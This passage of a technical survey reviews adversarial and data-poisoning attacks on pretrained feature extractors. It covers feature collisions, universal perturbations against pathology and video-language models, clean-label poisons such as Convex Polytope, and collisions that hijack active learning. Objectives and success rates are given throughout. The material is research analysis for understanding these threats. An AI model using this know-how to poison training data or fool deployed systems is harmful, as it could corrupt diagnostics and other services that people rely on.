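The method doesn't limit how much it changes the starting image, so the results are not small perturbations, and it works about as well from a blank image as from a face. On ordinary faces, the largest feature averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.2. When Rezaei and Liu aimed for a feature value of 50 instead of 1,000, the attack almost never worked. It therefore depends on feature values far above those that ordinary faces produce, whereas a collision gives the head values that it would also get from ordinary images.

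### Pushing the features away

*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that requires no target picture and no knowledge of the classes. It uses the extractor's original ImageNet head as a stand-in and pushes the picture towards another ImageNet class, to try to move the features far enough to mislead any other head. On a frozen ImageNet extractor with a new head for CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error from 22.1% to 66.2% with a budget of 8/255. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, about half of the attack's increase.

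This seems to conflict with the failure of Wang and colleagues' adversarial examples, which also relied on the original head. The results probably differ because their method looks for a change just large enough to cross that head's decision boundary, while the later attack uses the whole perturbation budget.

Later methods used universal perturbations, so the attacker can prepare a single δ in advance, without seeing the pictures it will spoil. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed theirs to survive fine-tuning. Since the first layer changes least when a developer fine-tunes a network, they chose the δ that maximises the average of

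‖f₁(x + δ)‖²,

where f₁ is the first layer's output. This floods the layer with strong responses that mask the useful ones. They used a budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, and fine-tuned each of three networks on ten tasks. The average error under attack was 72.2% for a ResNet-101, 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer.

They also found that an attack's success on the original task poorly predicts its success on new ones. On the ResNet-101, an older universal attack caused an error rate of 88% on ImageNet but only 44% on the fine-tuned models. The basic version of their own attack caused error rates of 37% on ImageNet and 67% on the fine-tuned models.

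Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a second network to generate the perturbation. The network learns to make altered pictures' features unlike the originals' and to change fine texture, which the researchers expected the extractor to rely on. They tested the attack on ResNet-18 extractors trained with 14 different methods, using a budget of 10/255 and heads for four datasets. Average success ranged from 61% to 88%, depending on the extractor. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture raised the range to 78% to 95%.

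AdvEncoder also disrupted image retrieval, which has no trained head and looks for stored pictures with similar features. On one dataset, retrieval precision fell from 63–81% to 22–25%.

In Zhou and colleagues' plots, altered pictures of all classes cluster together, away from the normal ones. A universal displacement may therefore produce near collisions among the altered pictures, even though it isn't designed to. The plots are weak evidence for this because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which distorts distances.

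### One noise pattern against seven pathology models

Pathology foundation models are extractors trained on microscope images of tissue, and developers use them to detect and grade cancer, among other tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, made a single noise pattern using one of these models, UNI2-h, and tested it on that model and six others. The pattern is the δ that minimises the average of

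cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 20/255,

so it turns the feature vectors away from their original directions. The search used 900 images and took about 13 minutes on one workstation.

The researchers trained a linear head on each extractor to recognise nine types of tissue, then added the pattern to images from patients outside the training set. UNI2-h's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell from 97.2% to 25.5% on Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% on Prov-GigaPath, although the attack didn't need those models' weights. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on any of the seven extractors, so these results are much clearer evidence than the CIFAR-10 result in *Headless Horseman*.

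The pattern was less effective on a different kind of image, lowering accuracy by only about 20% on six cancer types from another collection. The perturbation limit is also two and a half times the common 8/255, although the researchers describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

They also tailored noise to individual images, using the head as well as the feature extractor. Accuracy on those images fell to zero, but it was still 95% when the same noise was added to other images. A universal pattern is somewhat weaker on each image but works on nearly all of them.

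Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers because pathology models have learned to represent tissue in similar ways. The models' design may also matter. All seven are vision transformers, with a default patch width of 14 pixels, and the noise often shows a grid that lines up with the patches. The team has not yet tried the attack on convolutional networks.

They conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk. Their experiments support a narrower claim, since they tested only small tissue images classified by linear heads. A diagnostic system may combine features from many such images across a whole slide, and an attacker would also have to alter the digital files before the system reads them.

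### Video extractors and the models built on them

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, attacked models with far more complex heads. Their displacement attack tailors noise to each video, with a budget of 8/255. Its objective has three parts:

- The first increases the distance between the original and altered features.
- The second compares each frame's features with those of other frames as well as its own, so that the noise depends less on details of one version of the extractor.
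- The third makes the features of neighbouring frames unlike each other, because video models expect them to change smoothly.

Most of the improvement over a plain displacement attack came from the second part, and the third added little.

The first task was to find which actions occur in a long video and when. Three detectors built on a frozen copy of VideoMAE, a public video extractor, had a mean average precision of about 50 out of 100 without an attack. Using only the public VideoMAE, Lu and colleagues brought all three below 0.5. These detectors have large nonlinear modules on top of the extractor, so the attack does not depend on the model having a linear head.

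They then attacked language models that answer questions about videos. One of these, VideoLLaVA, uses a public encoder called LanguageBind. Noise crafted against that encoder turned 42.1% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones, averaged over 20 kinds of question, compared with 29.5% for a plain gradient attack. The noise overturned 79% of correct answers about fine-grained actions but only 20% of those about whether something had changed state.

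On another model, LLaVA-NeXT, the new attack overturned 61.4% of correct answers using noise made on SigLIP. A standard gradient attack with momentum overturned 59.1%, so most of the effect here came from using a suitable encoder, and the extra terms in the objective added only 2.3 percentage points.

### Giving many pictures the same features

Most attacks since 2020 have only displaced features. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) returned to collisions. The attacker picks one target picture x_t and tries to give every other picture the same feature vector, μ = f(x_t). This μ is a collision vector, a single vector to which an attacker maps many inputs.

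Lei and colleagues train a generator G that looks at a picture and outputs noise for it. The generator learns to minimise

2‖f(x + G(x)) − μ‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂,

where the first term brings the features to μ and the second keeps the noise small. After training, the generator can make noise for a new picture in one pass, whereas Wang and colleagues' 2018 attack needed about two minutes of optimisation for each pair.

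The paper's new contributions are the generator and much broader tests, which cover image retrieval, CLIP and extractors trained without labels. The paper describes its attack as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, but the 2018 attack was also targeted and did not use the head.

The main tests used ten ResNet-18 extractors trained on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the head gave the altered picture the same label as x_t. When both the attacker's pictures and the head's task came from CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded essentially every time. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, about what a ten-class classifier scores by giving every picture the same label. In a separate test with nine other target pictures, average success ranged from 84% to 100%, so the choice of target mattered only moderately.

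The paper gives no value for the budget ε, which makes its success rates hard to compare with those of other attacks. It does show that the amount of noise matters, since raising the weight on the feature term from 2 to 5 brought success to 100% on all three datasets but made the perturbations noticeable.

In one of their experiments, they replaced the generator with a single noise pattern for all pictures but kept the target. Average success fell from about 100% to 76% on one dataset, 35% on another and 9% on a third. A single pattern can move many pictures' features away from where they were, but a collision requires bringing them all to one chosen point, which usually takes different noise for each picture.

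The attack's success also depends on how distance is measured. With the angle between feature vectors instead of the straight-line distance, success varied between 0% and 100% depending on the extractor. The angle doesn't account for the vectors' lengths, which also affect a linear head's prediction.

Although the attack is called "targeted", the attacker cannot choose the label without knowing something about the task. The altered pictures should all get whatever label the head gives x_t. If x_t shows a butterfly and the head sorts vehicles, they should all get the vehicle label that the head assigns to the butterfly.

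### Collisions between pictures and text

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The target of a collision can then be a sentence. If h is the text encoder and t is a caption, the attacker looks for a small δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − h(t)‖₂.

This is a cross-modal collision. The attacker needs only the words "a photo of a truck", not a picture of one. A search engine that compares pictures with typed descriptions would rank the altered dog picture among its pictures of trucks.

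The head of such a system may not be secret either. CLIP can classify pictures without further training by comparing their vectors with those of captions, one for each class. Each caption's vector acts as a row of the weight matrix W, so anyone who can guess the captions can compute the whole head with the public text encoder.

Lei and colleagues tested their attack on CLIP using a target image, so their results concern collisions between images. The attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 100%, depending on the datasets. These results at least show that CLIP's broad training did not prevent collisions in its image encoder.

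X-Transfer, a 2025 attack by Huang and colleagues, combines many encoders to make perturbations that work across different versions of CLIP. Lu and colleagues included it in their LLaVA-NeXT test, where it overturned 32.2% of correct answers, about half as many as their own attack. An attack designed to work across many encoders may do worse than one optimised on a particular encoder, so this result doesn't show that X-Transfer is weak in the setting it was built for.

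### How far "any downstream task" holds

Several of these papers describe their attacks as independent of the downstream task. This is true of how the attacks are made, since none of the objectives contains the task's labels, but how well they work varies a great deal from task to task.

The effect of Ban and Dong's perturbations varied widely with the task and the feature extractor. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the perturbation made for a ResNet-50 caused an error of 95.3%, while the one for a ResNet-101 caused only 11.4%. On STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, the ResNet-50 perturbation caused an error of 45.1% and the ResNet-101 one 90.1%. An average over ten tasks hides the failures, and an attacker who does not know the task cannot tell in advance whether the attack will fail on it.

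The attack also works better when the attacker's own pictures resemble the developer's data, though it can work without that data. When Lei and colleagues trained their generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked heads for a set of animal photographs, average success fell to 61%, with a range from 21% to 98% across extractors. When they trained it on the animal photographs instead, average success on the same task was 98%.

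Together, the studies cover classification, retrieval, action detection and question answering. Classification with a light head is by far the most common test. Attacks that succeed there may not work on tasks that depend on local detail, such as counting cells or outlining tumours. Wang and colleagues leave such tasks in pathology to future work.

#### When the developer fine-tunes the extractor

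The 2018 study gives the widest range of results. The table shows how often the classifier gave an altered picture the target's label.

| Task | What the developer retrained | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | Last layer | 92.6% |
| 43 traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 layers | 43.7% |
| 102 kinds of flower | All layers | 1.1% |
| Ants and bees | All layers, with small updates | 87.4% |

The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in their extractors, budgets and numbers of classes. Still, the last two rows show that "fine-tuned" can mean very different things. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure for ants and bees to the short training and low learning rate, which barely changed the extractor's weights.

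The attacker also has to choose the right layer. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded most often at layer 10, the last layer the developer had left frozen. Later layers had been retrained and no longer matched the public network. Earlier layers still matched it, but they detect edges and lines, which are harder to imitate with a small change.

Lei and colleagues' newer attack did much better against fine-tuning. When the developer fine-tuned all layers on STL10, classifiers built on five of the six extractors still gave the target's label more than 99% of the time on average, and the sixth gave it 84% of the time. Lei and colleagues say the weights changed little because pretraining had already brought them close to their final values. If so, the result applies to light fine-tuning and does not contradict the failure on flowers.

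Further fine-tuning does not always protect a model from these attacks. Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model on STL10, and after 5 passes through the data it was 95.4% accurate on normal pictures and 55.0% accurate under attack. After 19 passes, its accuracy had risen to 97.0% on normal pictures but fallen to 29.0% under attack.

In Lu and colleagues' video tests, fine-tuning the extractor gave some protection against a plain displacement attack. A detector with a fine-tuned extractor scored 53 without an attack and 21 under the displacement attack, while detectors with frozen extractors scored 7 or 8 under the same attack. Lu and colleagues' full attack reduced the fine-tuned detector's score to about 4.

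#### When the attacker does not know the extractor

If the attacker cannot identify the extractor, they have to compute the perturbation on a different one and rely on it transferring. Earlier tests of collisions on ordinary networks found little transfer of the chosen features. Lei and colleagues report much more transfer. They trained generators on four extractors and tried each on eight others. Average success, excluding the extractor used for training, was between 56% and 81%.

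The difference probably comes from how similar their extractors are, since all are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and differ only in training method. Even then, transfer was sometimes poor. A generator trained on the SwAV extractor succeeded 93% of the time against SimCLR but only 4% of the time against VIbCReg.

An attacker can also optimise one pattern against several extractors. Wang and colleagues did this for pathology models and found that using more extractors made the damage to unseen models broader and more even. The pattern did less damage to each model it was optimised on, because noise that works against one network may not work against another.

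The hardest test so far involved two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini, both since superseded. Lu and colleagues had no access to either model's weights, so they computed the noise using SigLIP, and they doubled the limit on pixel changes to 16/255. The noise turned 48.8% of Gemini's correct answers about actions in videos into wrong ones, and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Some of these errors may be due to the noise being stronger. The attack also aimed only to move a video's features away from their original values, so the results do not show that an attacker could make a hidden encoder mistake one chosen video for another.

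## Correctly labelled training images that collide with a chosen target

The attacks described so far change the picture that the model classifies. An attacker who can't do that may still be able to add pictures to the training data. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one photograph of a fish as a dog. They take a photograph of a dog, alter it slightly until it has nearly the same features as the fish, and post it online. A developer collects the picture and correctly labels it "dog". The head receives only the feature vector, so training pushes it to classify vectors like the fish's as "dog", and it later gives the original fish photograph that label too.

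Researchers call the altered dog image the poison, the original the base and the fish image the target. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but it can send its own emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

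### Making the poison

Let x_d be the dog and x_t the fish. The attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖₂² + β‖x − x_d‖₂².

The first term brings the features to the fish's, and the second keeps the picture close to the dog. There is no fixed limit ε here. Instead, β sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. The search starts from the dog and alternates between two steps:

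1. Take a gradient step of size λ that brings the features closer to the fish's. Call the result x̂.
2. Pull the picture part of the way back to the dog by setting x = (x̂ + λβx_d)/(1 + λβ).

The second step, called a proximal step, is a weighted average. If λβ is 0.25 and the first step has raised a pixel value from 100 to 110, the second step sets it to (110 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25 = 108.

### One poison for each target

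Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public ImageNet network. They froze it and trained a linear head to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They then attacked 1,099 test pictures separately, making one poison image for each. They stopped adjusting the poison after 1,000 steps, or earlier if its features came within 3 units of the target's, which was the smallest distance between the features of any two training pictures. They then added the poison to the training set and trained a new head from scratch.

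All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4, so a developer checking it would probably not notice anything wrong. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The collision attack also succeeded every time when the researchers limited the change in each pixel value to 2 steps out of 255.

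The poison works by rotating the head's decision boundary. In a two-dimensional example, ordinary dogs lie near (10, 0), ordinary fish lie near (−10, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line midway between them. The target is an unusual fish at (−2, 5), and the poison has the same features but is labelled "dog". The boundary has to rotate by at least 21.8°, the angle whose tangent is 2/5, to put the poison on the dog side. This rotation also puts the target on the dog side, but leaves the ordinary dogs and fish on their own sides. In the InceptionV3 experiments, the boundary rotated by 23° on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data.

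Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. Their head had 2,048 weights but only 1,801 training examples, including the poison. A linear head with more weights than examples can fit every label unless the data contain duplicates, so theirs was certain to fit the poison's label too. A head with too few weights to fit every label might misclassify the poison and keep the same decision boundary.

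Adding classes also adds weights to the head. With cats as a third class, the head had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 examples, and the attack succeeded on all 100 targets the researchers tried.

A head that fits the poison may still classify the target correctly. By the near-collision condition, the target is certain to get the poison's label only if the head scores that label far enough above the other classes on the poison, given the remaining distance between the two feature vectors.

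### When the developer trains the whole network

The attack is much weaker if the developer also trains the extractor, because training can then move the poison's features instead of the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, then trained it further on the same data plus one poison, an image of a frog with nearly the same feature vector as an image of an airplane. After the further training, the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, and the network still classified the airplane correctly. The boundary had hardly moved, but the early layers had changed so that the noise on the frog no longer made its features resemble an airplane's.

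To make the poisons harder to separate from the target, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it, usually at 30% opacity. They also made about 50 poisons, each from a different base image. The network had to learn features that separated all 50 from the target, and often failed. The decision boundary still rotated by only a fraction of a degree, but training moved the target's features into the base class along with those of the poisons.

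With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the network classify a randomly chosen airplane as a frog 53% of the time. The success rate was 70% on the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

In the example the researchers examined, the attack failed when they left out any one of the overlay, the collision or the variety of bases. Fifty poisons built from a single frog made the network robust to noise on that frog, as adversarial training would.

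A 30% overlay is also a large change. Where the base is black and the target is white, it changes a pixel value by about 77 out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is often hard to recognise in small pictures, especially for someone who has not seen the target, but acknowledge that some of the frogs do not look clean.

### Surrounding a target when the extractor is unknown

If the attacker doesn't know which extractor the developer uses, a poison made to collide with the target in one network usually fails, because the two pictures may have quite different features in another. The attacker can train several substitute networks and look for a poison that collides with the target in all of them, but each network adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the search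 then tends to make the target visible in the poison. When they altered pictures of hooks to match a fish, one hook picture showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish.

Their own attack, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons and places them around the target in feature space. None of them has to collide with it. The target's feature vector only has to be a weighted average of theirs:

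f(x_t) = Σⱼ cⱼ f(xⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1.

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear head that labels all the poisons "dog" must also label the target "dog". The lead of "dog" over any other class is a linear function of the features plus a constant, so the target's lead is the same weighted average of the poisons' leads, which are all positive. For example, if three poisons have leads of 4, 1 and 1 and weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, the target's lead is 2.5. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, some linear head gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

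The attack measures how far the target is from this region in each substitute network i, and minimises

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x_t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖₂² / ‖fᵢ(x_t)‖₂²,

while keeping every poison within the budget ε of its base. The weights cᵢⱼ may differ from one network to another. The researchers also switched off random units in the substitutes at each step, a technique called dropout, which gives the effect of many more networks without storing them.

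The main test used five poisoned images of ships to make a classifier mistake a frog for a ship. The developer's training set had 500 images, and each pixel value could change by at most 0.1 of its range, or 25.5 steps out of 255. The poisons were crafted on 18 substitute extractors and tested on frozen extractors of eight designs, two of which were not among the substitutes. The Convex Polytope attack succeeded about half of the time or more on most of the eight designs, while ordinary feature collisions never succeeded more than half of the time on any of them.

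When the developer trained the whole network, surrounding the target at the last layer almost never worked. Surrounding it at several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% on network designs that were among the attacker's substitutes.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in this method. Once the target is inside the region, the objective is zero, so the search does not move it further in. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. To place the target at the centre, the paper sets all the weights to 1/k for k poisons, so that the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's.

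Fixing the weights also makes the attack much faster, since finding them had taken most of the time. With five poisons and 18 substitutes, 4,000 steps took 47 minutes on average instead of 1,002. To test whether centring made the attack more successful, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. Success was generally higher when the weights were more even.

Centring improved success by only about 7 percentage points on frozen extractors, even when the researchers averaged three random versions of each substitute at every step. The same method improved success by almost 27 points when the developer trained the whole network.

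Success also rose with the number of poisons, from 28% with three to 58% with ten in a shorter run of 800 steps. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 increased success from 4.5% to 40%, but raising it further added little.

Another version of the attack averages the features of several photographs of the target object. With five photographs of a car from different angles, it worked on about half of the unseen angles, over 16 percentage points more than with a single photograph.

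In all of these tests, the substitutes had trained on the same pictures as the developer's extractor, which gave the attacker an important advantage. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different pictures from the same dataset, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, and centring made hardly any difference.

### How much the results depend on the test

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original tests of several attacks and then changed one condition at a time. They repeated each test 100 times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

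| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% |
| Poisons limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Developer uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% |
| Pretraining with random crops, flips and a common optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| Extractor pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

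The two columns are not a direct comparison. The original test of feature collision trained a whole AlexNet, whereas the one for Convex Polytope trained only a linear head on a ResNet-18, which is why the third row shows no change for it. (For the fourth row, the paper's text gives 19% for Convex Polytope and its appendix 12%.)

The drop for flipped pictures matters for attacks on physical objects because someone who wants a camera to misclassify their car usually can't predict the exact picture it will take. Using several photographs of the target, as Aghakhani and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

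Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a standard test. For CIFAR-10, the developer trains a linear head on a frozen extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100. The training set has 250 images per class, and 25 of the 2,500 are poisons with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, the attacker may add 250 poisons.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unknown extractor |
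|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

(The online leaderboard of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives 32% for feature collision on an unknown TinyImageNet extractor, but the paper gives 2% in both its main text and its appendix.)

Knowing the extractor matters more here than the choice of attack. Bullseye Polytope is highly effective on a known extractor but succeeds only about one time in ten on an unknown one. The attacker crafted these poisons on a single network, though. With 250 poisons, using several networks instead of one raised the success of feature collision on unknown CIFAR-10 extractors from 17% to 69%. But 250 is the number of training images in a whole class, so few attackers could add that many.

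The 22% result for feature collision also shows that overfitting is not enough. A ten-class head on ResNet-18's 512 features has 5,120 weights for 2,500 pictures, so by the earlier count it should be able to fit every poison. More likely, the poisons don't match the target's features closely enough. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values. By the square-root formula for random linear features, matching the 512 features of a picture that differs by 0.3 per value takes a typical change of 0.3 × √(512/3,072) = 0.12, or 31 steps out of 255, but the test allows only 8. Bullseye Polytope probably does better because only the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's, so the errors of individual poisons can cancel out.

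Even 25 poisons may be hard to place. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled that source would therefore control roughly a tenth of the class if the developer used everything the search returned. A developer who labels only some of the pictures might leave the poisons out.

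### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The large gap between the attacks persists in a recent test by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), *SAGE*. They added 500 poisons to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, with budgets of 8, 16 and 22 steps out of 255, and attacked a ResNet-18 whose pretrained extractor the attacker knew. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

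Checking images by eye may not help much. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labelled poisons with altered features.

Success rates can differ widely between targets, even when the average is high. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks, trying to get each of 100 airplane pictures misclassified as each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than two trials out of five. These attacks used gradient matching, which is a method for networks trained from scratch and does not require a collision.

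Xu and colleagues can predict which targets are vulnerable without running an attack. They train clean models from many random starting points and record how often each model classifies a target picture correctly during training. Pictures that models often get wrong are easier targets, which fits the earlier finding that airplanes classified with low confidence were easier to get misclassified as frogs. They also measure how large a single gradient step on the weights must be to give the picture the attacker's label. This second measure requires only a finished model, so people could use it to check how vulnerable their own pictures are with a public model.

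Other recent work uses collisions to plant backdoors, which make a model misclassify any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) does this for speech, by giving correctly labelled recordings the features of trigger-containing recordings from another class. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), notes that clean-label and collision attacks typically need more knowledge of the model or substitute data, and more elaborate optimisation.

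The main experiments by Han and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues use ResNet-18 and VGG-16, so they provide little evidence about heads on newer encoders such as DINOv2 or SigLIP. A different kind of poisoning, meant to make a classifier worse on all pictures, has been tested on a vision transformer and on CLIP.

### Lowering accuracy on every picture

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, studied this kind of attack on linear heads. The attacker knows the extractor, the training data and the training procedure, and adds correctly labelled poisons to the training set. The attack has three stages:

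1. Choose weights for the head that give poor accuracy.
2. Find feature vectors that would make training settle on those weights. On clean data, the gradient of the loss pushes the head away from bad weights. The attacker looks for vectors whose gradient cancels this push.
3. Alter real pictures until they have these feature vectors, using the same two alternating steps as Shafahi and colleagues.

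The second stage works almost perfectly. On a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a CIFAR-10 head trained on clean data reached 93.03% accuracy. Inserting 1,500 chosen feature vectors, equal to 3% of the training set, directly into the training data lowered this to 50.01%. A real attacker has to supply pictures, though, and the third stage is much harder. Adding 1,500 poisoned pictures lowered accuracy to 71.50% with a strong penalty on visible changes (β = 0.25) and to 59.58% with a weaker one (β = 0.1).

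Most of this damage came from a minority of the poisons, whose pixel values were far outside the normal range. These outliers made up 12% of the poisons in the first case and 18% in the second, and an ordinary image file probably couldn't store such values. When Lu and colleagues removed them and retrained the head, accuracy recovered to 85.82% in the first case and 86.38% in the second, undoing about two thirds and four fifths of the damage.

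The remaining loss was about 7 percentage points, and the results on other extractors were similar. After removing outliers, Lu and colleagues measured a loss of 6.3 points on a vision transformer and 7.1 points on CLIP's image encoder. The loss was larger, at 15.3 points, when they used the ResNet-50 to detect cancer in tissue images, which look very different from its pretraining data. That head was only 79.12% accurate on this two-class task to begin with.

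The third stage is hard even though targeted collisions on known extractors are often easy. Lu and colleagues call for more study of this. One likely reason is that a target's feature vector comes from a real picture, whereas the vectors from the second stage may not correspond to any picture.

Freezing the extractor also limited the damage from a much more powerful attacker, who could add noise to every training picture. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.42% to 18.89% for a network trained from scratch, but only from 93.03% to 85.15% for a linear head on the frozen ResNet-50.

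## Collisions that decide which examples an active learner asks about

A poisoned picture does no harm unless the developer labels it and trains on it. Developers often collect far more pictures than they can afford to label, and many use active learning, in which a partly trained model chooses which pictures a person labels next. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) showed that feature collisions can control this choice. In most of the paper's tests, nearly the whole labelling budget went to the attacker's pictures. The finished classifier was less accurate overall, not just on one chosen target.

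### Choosing which pictures to label

Active learning starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. The developer then repeats three steps until the labelling budget runs out:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Score every example in the pool with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. Have a human annotator label the examples with the highest scores, and add them to the labelled set.

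The most common acquisition functions measure how uncertain the model is, according to Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. Entropy sampling, the one that Müller and Böttinger attacked, gives each example the score

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i. With ten classes, H is largest when every class has a probability of 10%, which gives ln 10 = 2.30. If the model splits its probability evenly between two classes, H is ln 2 = 0.69. If it gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, H is 0.50. Two similar rules are least confidence, which picks the examples whose top class has the lowest probability, and margin sampling, which picks those with the smallest gap between the top two classes.

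Frozen extractors suit active learning because the developer retrains the model after every round, and a small head on stored feature vectors trains quickly. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) uses the same design, so the setup that Müller and Böttinger attacked is still in use, though with newer extractors.

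### Mapping every poison to one vector

The attacker knows which public extractor the developer uses and can add altered, unlabelled pictures to the pool. The attacker doesn't know the head or the acquisition function and can't change the labels, which the annotator assigns correctly.

For each picture x, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖₂ + β‖δ‖₂.

The collision vector μ is the same for every picture, so pictures of a bird, a horse and a truck end up with nearly the same features. The annotator still gives them three different labels.

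Müller and Böttinger set μ to the zero vector. They say that a vector of ones or the average of the features could also be used, but that zero worked best. They say this is because gradient descent converges more easily and because ordinary pictures hardly ever have all-zero features, which should make the head uncertain about the poisons.

The way ReLU works supports the first reason. ResNet-50's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so the attacker can make a feature zero by making the values before the ReLU zero or negative, without having to match exact values. This may be why the search succeeds here, while Lu and colleagues struggled to match the feature vectors they had calculated.

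The second reason is incomplete, because an unusual feature vector doesn't necessarily make a head uncertain. Rezaei and Liu's attack images, for example, had highly unusual features but made the classifier very confident. The zero vector matters here because it gives a linear head no evidence for any class.

Müller and Böttinger also improved the attack in two ways. They started from the pictures whose features were already closest to μ, which for μ = 0 are the ones with the shortest feature vectors. They used the same number of pictures from each class so that no label would dominate among the poisons.

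The penalty on visible changes was very weak: for images, they set β to 0.00001. An STL10 picture has 27,648 colour values, and changing every one by the full 255 steps would add only 0.42 to the objective, compared with the 107.7 that remained when the search ended. The four poisons they show look almost the same as the originals, probably because the search starts from the original picture and runs for only 500 steps. But they report neither the average size of the noise nor a test with human annotators.

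### Results on images and audio

The researchers used ResNet-50 for the image datasets STL10 and CIFAR-10, and the public audio network YAMNet for recordings of ten spoken commands. They trained each head on 20 clean examples, then used entropy sampling to choose 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisons. Making one poison took one to two minutes on an ordinary processor, so making all 500 for STL10 would take about 16 hours.

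The last column of the table gives the number of clean examples in the final training set, including the 20 that the head started with.

| Data | Layers in head | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Poisons selected | Expected from random selection | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 20 |
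| Audio | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 20 |
| STL10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% | 104 |
| Audio | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 21 |

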